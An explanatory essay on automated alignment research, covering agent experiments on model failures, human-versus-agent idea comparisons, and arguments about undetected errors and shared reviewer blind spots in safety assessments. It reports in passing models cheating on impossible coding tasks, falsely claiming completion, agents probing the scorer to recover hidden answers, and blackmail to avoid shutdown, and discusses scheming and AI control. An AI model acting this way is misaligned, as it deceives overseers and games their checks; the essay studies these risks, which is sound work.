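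The literature survey may have both raised the agents' scores and led them to converge on similar methods. Without internet access, teams with a survey closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap, and teams without one closed 20.7%. Removing the shared forum from the full system lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. These results are only suggestive, because they come from single runs, and repeat runs of the same set-up could vary by more than these differences. A survey of published methods and a leaderboard are both likely to draw agents toward the same few techniques.

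### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people. These people had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

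The people never saw any results, so they couldn't fix or tune their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Several ideas might have passed after a small adjustment, which an agent would have made on its next attempt, so the researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which gives them an advantage even if none of the measurements is noisy. For deception, there were six human ideas and about 160 from the agents. If human and agent ideas were equally good on average and their ranking were random, an agent would have the best idea about 96% of the time. The same calculation for each failure gives the agents about a 77% chance of winning all seven. Winning all seven is therefore weak evidence that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's.

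Some of the published comparisons exaggerate the agents' lead further. Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception, the average of their best methods over several runs, with 20% for the average human idea. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82%, which Anthropic describes as 20% better than the best human idea. That would put the best human idea, which was developed without any experiments, at about 68%.

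These two deception methods both collect a model's answers to plain questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. A model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but agree that it is Sydney when the user offers a tip or mentions a document that says so. The researcher concentrated on the questions where pressure changed the model's answer most often. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, to keep the model from learning to contradict everything it read. Both additions are sensible, but neither departs from the literature.

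Ranking high on the leaderboard may not add much safety, either. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, a mid-leaderboard method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The researchers checked only four methods for each of these two failures, but if the pattern is general, being the best of 150 matters less than the benchmark scores suggest.

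Agents still do this kind of search cheaply, at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the study paid people. A person who could run 150 experiments might do as well or better, but would probably take much longer.

### Requiring novelty

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also measured how unusual the ideas were. Three Claude models searched the web for earlier work and rated, from 1 to 100, how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of each idea. Scores from 21 to 40 indicate an obvious combination of standard techniques, and scores from 41 to 60 a less obvious adaptation. The 30 human ideas averaged 42, a matched sample of the agents' ideas 33, and the agents' winning methods 36. By this measure the human ideas were somewhat more original, though AI judges of novelty have agreed poorly with scientists in earlier tests.

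The researchers then repeated two of the searches with a filter. Agents could train a model only after a Claude judge had rated the method's surprise above 60. Agents could revise and resubmit a method any number of times.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise, winner without filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise, winner with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed without filter | 23% | 41% |
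| Gap closed with filter | 34% | 41% |
| Safety audit of the filtered winner | Worse than without the filter | Much better than without the filter |

The rise in surprise is close to automatic, because methods scoring below 60 never entered the search. With unlimited attempts, the agents could also have learned to describe a method in ways that impressed the judge. The human score for power seeking comes from a single idea, because only one person submitted one.

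Methods that a judge considered surprising closed at least as much of the safety gap on the benchmarks as conventional ones, so the agents can do more than apply the published techniques they usually prefer. They evidently had workable alternatives but didn't try them until someone ruled out the obvious methods.

But the audits and benchmarks gave different results. The new sycophancy method closed more of the gap on the tests, but in open-ended conversations it was only slightly better than no training at all. The new power-seeking method was far safer in conversation, although it did no better on the tests. With one filtered run per failure, either result could be due to chance. They suggest that novelty makes the outcome less predictable rather than better on average. Similarly, highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up at the top or bottom of the citation rankings.

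### Human starting points

The researchers tested whether agents do better when they start from people's ideas, which may be somewhat more original. They launched 30 runs that each began with one of the human proposals. The agents had to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs ended with about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas therefore added little to what the agents could find themselves, at least on problems with a large literature.

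The researchers also tested diversity directly. On jailbreaks, they compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents all started from the same one, and teams whose agents each started from a different one. Over seven runs of each, all three kinds of team performed about the same, with the teams given no human ideas slightly ahead.

Different starting ideas broadened the search only briefly. The entropy across eight families of method began at 1.9 bits for teams with five starting ideas and 1.5 bits for teams with one, equivalent to about 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, the entropy was near 0.4 bits for all the teams, roughly the value when ten of every 11 methods belong to the same family.

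### Why diversity helped in April but not in August

Part of the answer is that the August teams didn't stay diverse. In April, the agents with assigned directions kept exploring different families, while in August the teams with five starting ideas were soon exploring as narrow a range as the other teams. The August result shows that a varied start isn't enough, but not whether a team that stayed varied would have done better.

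The starting points also differed in kind. In April each agent received a vague direction and had to develop its own ideas, while in August it received a complete proposal and instructions to implement it first. In the smaller April trials, specific ideas had worked much worse than vague directions, though Claude rather than a person had written those ideas. Nobody tried vague, distinct directions in August.

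The problems probably differed too, although this is conjecture. Most published methods for weak-to-strong supervision recovered only about 0.2 of the gap on these tasks, so a team that settled early on a familiar one risked missing a much better one. For many of the August failures, by contrast, the literature already contained a technique that worked fairly well. Suppose only one of eleven families contains an excellent method, and nobody knows which. Nine agents working in nine different families would have an 82% chance of including the right one, compared with 18% if they crowded into two. Spreading out gains little if the most popular family is already a good one.

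Another conjecture is that the August agents were better at abandoning a poor family of methods on their own, so they had less need for someone to assign them a better one. They used a newer model and could consult a survey of the literature. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from imitation to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it performed better.

Chance may also have made the April effect look larger than it is, since that comparison had one team on each side and the August comparison had seven. But some outside evidence supports the April result. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues which found that agents with more diverse ideas did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. That is a correlation, and more capable agents may both have more ideas and get better results.

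Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude from their ten main runs that diversity and performance are unrelated, because diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. They note in an appendix that the data can also be read differently, because the agents made about 80% of their total progress in the first quarter of a run, when their ideas were slightly more varied. But in most searches the easiest gains come early, so neither reading is strong evidence about cause. A better test would give the five agents on a team distinct but vague directions, check that they kept to them, and compare several such teams with teams that had no directions. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so other groups could run this test.

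## Alignment research that has no score to optimise

A program scored the methods that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers tried, but many questions in alignment can't be scored that way. For example, someone has to judge whether the result of an honesty test in an artificial setting is evidence of how a far more capable model will behave in real use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could get such judgements wrong in ways reviewers don't notice, and that developers could then release a dangerous model believing it to be safe. If this is right, unusual ideas are a particular problem, because few of them are sound and reviewers have to reject nearly all of the unsound ones.

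### Errors that reviewers don't notice

The argument concerns a plan, proposed by several researchers, for developers to use today's agents to work out how to align the next model, which then helps align the one after it. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so any mistakes the agents make are accidental.

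Some research tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem. Others are fuzzy, meaning they lack clear criteria and experts may reasonably disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

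Agents trained on reviewers' judgements learn to produce work that reviewers approve of. Where approval is a poor guide to truth, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments contradicted it, but alignment researchers can't safely wait for evidence of that kind, because the most direct test of whether a powerful model would cause serious harm is to give it the chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the same trade-off, in which more direct feedback is less safe to collect.

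Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that agents' errors would be harder to find. Training agents for approval favours convincing mistakes. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Eventually, agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

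The evidence for this is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Those failures are easy to catch because nobody could have completed the tasks. Anthropic's April experiment offers a closer parallel. Wen and colleagues hid the correct answers from their agents, but the agents recovered some by changing the answer to one question, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On the coding test, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher's labels irrelevant. The researchers had not predicted these tricks and discovered them only afterwards, on a problem with a score, where a suspiciously good result stands out.

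### Ten reassuring papers

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability that the model is scheming to about 0.1%.

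Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. The probability that it passes all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

The probability of scheming after ten passes is therefore 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%. One good test of the theory itself could change that figure more than all of them, but a team of agents that keeps returning to the same few approaches is unlikely to propose one.

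### Would people trust the research too much?

One objection is that people will give AI-written research less weight once they know it contains hidden errors. A million papers by agents might then persuade developers no more than a few thousand papers by people would. Much of the effort would go to waste, but nobody would become overconfident.

This kind of distrust helps less when the papers share an error. In the example above, suppose developers cautiously assume that a scheming model passes each test 70% of the time instead of 50%. Ten passes then leave a 3% probability of scheming, still well below 9%, and ten more bring it below 0.1%. Treating every paper as weaker evidence only delays the false confidence, because developers still count the papers as independent.

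Another objection is that alignment researchers already get useful feedback from the world. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved during 2025, according to automated audits and other evidence, and that simple changes to training were very effective. The rate at which models took harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown, fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

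But Leike, one of the researchers behind the April experiment, also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. His plan only requires people to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superhuman model themselves. He expects they can check its work, since alignment is their own expertise.

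Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, challenged this in the comments on Leike's post. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose that protection. He added that judgement calls occur throughout a project, down to which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't check them separately. Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry, but replied that people will go on evaluating the important results for some time and that most of the small judgement calls don't matter much.

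Leike's reply is reasonable for research that people can judge well. It is weaker for hard fuzzy tasks, where he says Anthropic has made little progress despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. Bowkis and colleagues show how a misleading assessment could arise, but not how likely one is, which depends partly on how often reviewers approve mistaken work.

### What false approvals do to unusual ideas

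Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 proposals and accepts 90% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for different kinds of proposal and rates of false approval. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Proposals | Sound | Unsound ones the reviewer accepts | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30% | 20% | 2,700 | 1,400 | 66% |
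| Unusual | 1% | 20% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Unusual, stricter reviewer | 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The same reviewer is fairly useful for conventional proposals but almost useless for unusual ones. Getting better at recognising sound proposals would barely help: if the reviewer accepted all of them, and still accepted 20% of the unsound ones, the share of accepted unusual proposals that are sound would rise only from 4% to 5%. Rejecting more of the unsound proposals would make far more difference. If agents learned to write so persuasively that the reviewer accepted 40% of the unsound proposals, the share would fall to about 2%.

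In mathematics, a proof checker almost never approves a wrong proof, so a company can reasonably try thousands of unlikely attempts. An alignment team without such a check has good reason to prefer conventional proposals, even if its models generate plenty of unusual ones. So the preference for conventional ideas can come from how proposals are reviewed as well as from the model.

How much a false approval matters depends on what follows it. A 4% success rate may be acceptable when a team is choosing which experiments to run, because the experiments will eliminate many of the bad ideas, but it is terrible when the proposal is an argument that a model is safe to release.

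### When reviewers share blind spots

Adding reviewers can help if they judge independently. If three independent reviewers each have the original 20% rate, and a proposal needs approval from all three, about 73 sound and 79 unsound proposals are approved. The sound share is then 48%, the same as with the strict reviewer. If the three are copies that make the same mistakes, the share stays at 4%.

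Partial overlap in the errors reviewers miss also greatly reduces the share of accepted proposals that are sound. Suppose 5% of the unsound proposals contain an error that no reviewer can see. At least 495 unsound proposals will then pass, however many reviewers read them, so at most 17% of the accepted proposals will be sound, even if every sound proposal passes.

Language models seem to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

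Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone, including people. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the result, since two good models could agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. That might explain some of the extra agreement among accurate models. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Less accurate models scored higher than they should have, because errors they shared with the grading model were marked correct.

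*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations mean little without a comparison with human forecasters on the same questions, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

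Different models can still catch one another's mistakes. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records three runs of a system that searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem without a proof checker. The system accepted a solution only if three models approved it. One of them approved three attempts that GPT rejected, so a system that relied on that model alone would have announced a solution three times. However, in 10 of the 12 rounds of checking, one of the three models returned an error or an unreadable answer. The system counted this as a rejection and raised no alarm, so it couldn't have accepted even a correct proof in those rounds.

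None of these studies tested judgements about alignment proposals. They suggest that agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, but nobody has measured how much weaker for this kind of work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that developers who rely on agreement often don't show that it predicts correctness. It adds that discussion among agents can reduce the independence that made their disagreements informative.

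### Where three alignment ideas came from

We can better judge whether models' conventional ideas are a handicap here by looking at what kind of novelty alignment has needed so far. Three established ideas have quite different histories.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who couldn't have answered it alone judges who is right. The theory comes from the study of computational complexity, where researchers in the 1980s developed interactive proofs. In these, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, and can confirm claims it could never have worked out for itself. The 2018 paper showed that in an idealised setting, a judge limited to a practical number of steps could settle far harder questions with two perfect debaters than by checking a single written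 proof. (In technical terms, the judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, instead of only those in NP.)

Debate borrowed from interactive proofs, which are also part of computer science but fairly distant from machine learning. Few machine learning researchers would have looked there for a way to train a model. The idea of training the debaters against each other came from a closer source, programs that learn games such as Go by playing themselves.

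Irving also co-authored Bowkis's paper, which explains where debate falls short for safety assessments. Debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so an opponent can win by exposing one bad step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence with overlapping assumptions. Such an assessment may have no bad step for an opponent to expose, as with the ten papers.

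Sparse autoencoders have a longer history. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program could learn to describe small patches of photographs with a few active elements from a large set. The elements it learned resembled the patterns that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. Their method, sparse coding, and the sparse autoencoders now used on language models both minimise a quantity of roughly this form:

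loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The input x was a patch of a photograph in 1996 and is now a model's internal activity. Its reconstruction is x̂, fᵢ is how strongly element i is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many elements at once. In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders to break a language model's activity into elements that people could interpret.

Researchers brought sparse coding from the study of the visual cortex to language models in small steps. Machine-learning researchers had used sparse autoencoders since the 2000s, and others had applied sparse coding to the vectors that represent words. In 2021 a team that included Olshausen applied it to a transformer. By 2023 the idea required borrowing only from closely related work, and a judge of novelty might reasonably have called it an obvious next step, yet it became one of the most widely used tools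 in the field.

AI control comes closest to displacing a dominant idea. Most earlier work had tried to give a model good aims or to find out whether it had them. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a model might be trying to cause harm and asked how people could still use it safely. In one arrangement, a weaker but trusted model inspects the stronger model's code and passes suspicious cases to a person. The techniques were familiar from computer security, and the main novelty was the question. Developers still try to align their models, so control has only partly displaced the earlier approach.

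Three famous successes can't show which kind of novelty is most productive, but they suggest that searching for unusual combinations would find some useful ideas and miss others. The method of Artiles and colleagues might in principle have paired interactive proofs with training. But it has no step for dropping an assumption, as work on control did, and it would have scored the last step toward sparse autoencoders as too readily available.

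All three ideas also gave later researchers something to measure. They can score a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error, and a control arrangement by how much harm an attacking model does. Agents can now work to improve those scores because people first had ideas that no score could have selected. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to begin inventing their own metrics. A hidden flaw in one of these metrics would affect all the research that relied on it.

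### Taste, diversity and the division of labour

Researchers disagree about how much automated alignment research needs "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions before the results are in. Wen and colleagues suggest that diversity might substitute for taste, if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well. They note that an elegant statistical model of which labels to trust may do worse than simple self-distillation. Leike similarly proposes letting models try many things, including those a person with taste would skip, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments.

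This works if the filter is reliable. Repeating an experiment shows whether the result is real, but not whether it is relevant to alignment. Ten repetitions of an irrelevant honesty test would be as misleading as ten papers that share a false theory.

Wen and colleagues would divide the work between agents and researchers. Agents could take over well-specified problems, which take researchers' time away from the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes work that improves a number, normal science that people can check with experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research that they can evaluate only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, and expects the agents that do the empirical work to help with the conceptual research too, for example by testing methods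 of supervision.

This is the most convincing of the proposals, because it uses agents for work that can be checked well and aims that work at problems that can't. Its weakness is that judgement takes time. Leike says researchers spend only a very small part of their time on decisions based on taste. If that part were 10%, automating everything else would make researchers at most ten times as fast. Agents would also produce many more results to judge, so the gain would probably be smaller.

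A more pessimistic view is that models can't supply the new concepts that the hard part needs. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski asked for examples of models producing insights absent from their training data. Cole Wyeth predicted that there were none, arguing that models solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods and can't do novel research. Demski thought it plausible that there were some, but had little evidence beyond a rumour about a chemistry problem.

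Wyeth's prediction was proved wrong in 2026. By August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) treated it as established that models make novel discoveries, and examined how much they had raised the overall rate. It found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software flaws, somewhat in mathematics, and not dramatically in optimisation. Three months later, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

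Pessimists could still be right about a narrower claim, that models can't find good concepts where no test for them exists. The discoveries of software flaws and proofs don't refute this, because people can test a flaw by exploiting it and check a proof by machine. Evidence will be hard to get, since a success is hard to recognise without a test. Carlsmith points out that people have a poor record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields such as philosophy, so agents may not have to do very well to match them.

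Wen and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that models will supply concepts people can't understand. Reviewers would find it hard to accept such concepts even if they were sound. For now, the researchers spend far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would inventing them. They expect this to change if developers reward only results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

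Researchers could measure some of these risks now. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with agents' help. If the collection included both conventional and unusual proposals, researchers could measure the rate of false approvals for each kind and use those rates in place of the invented 20%.
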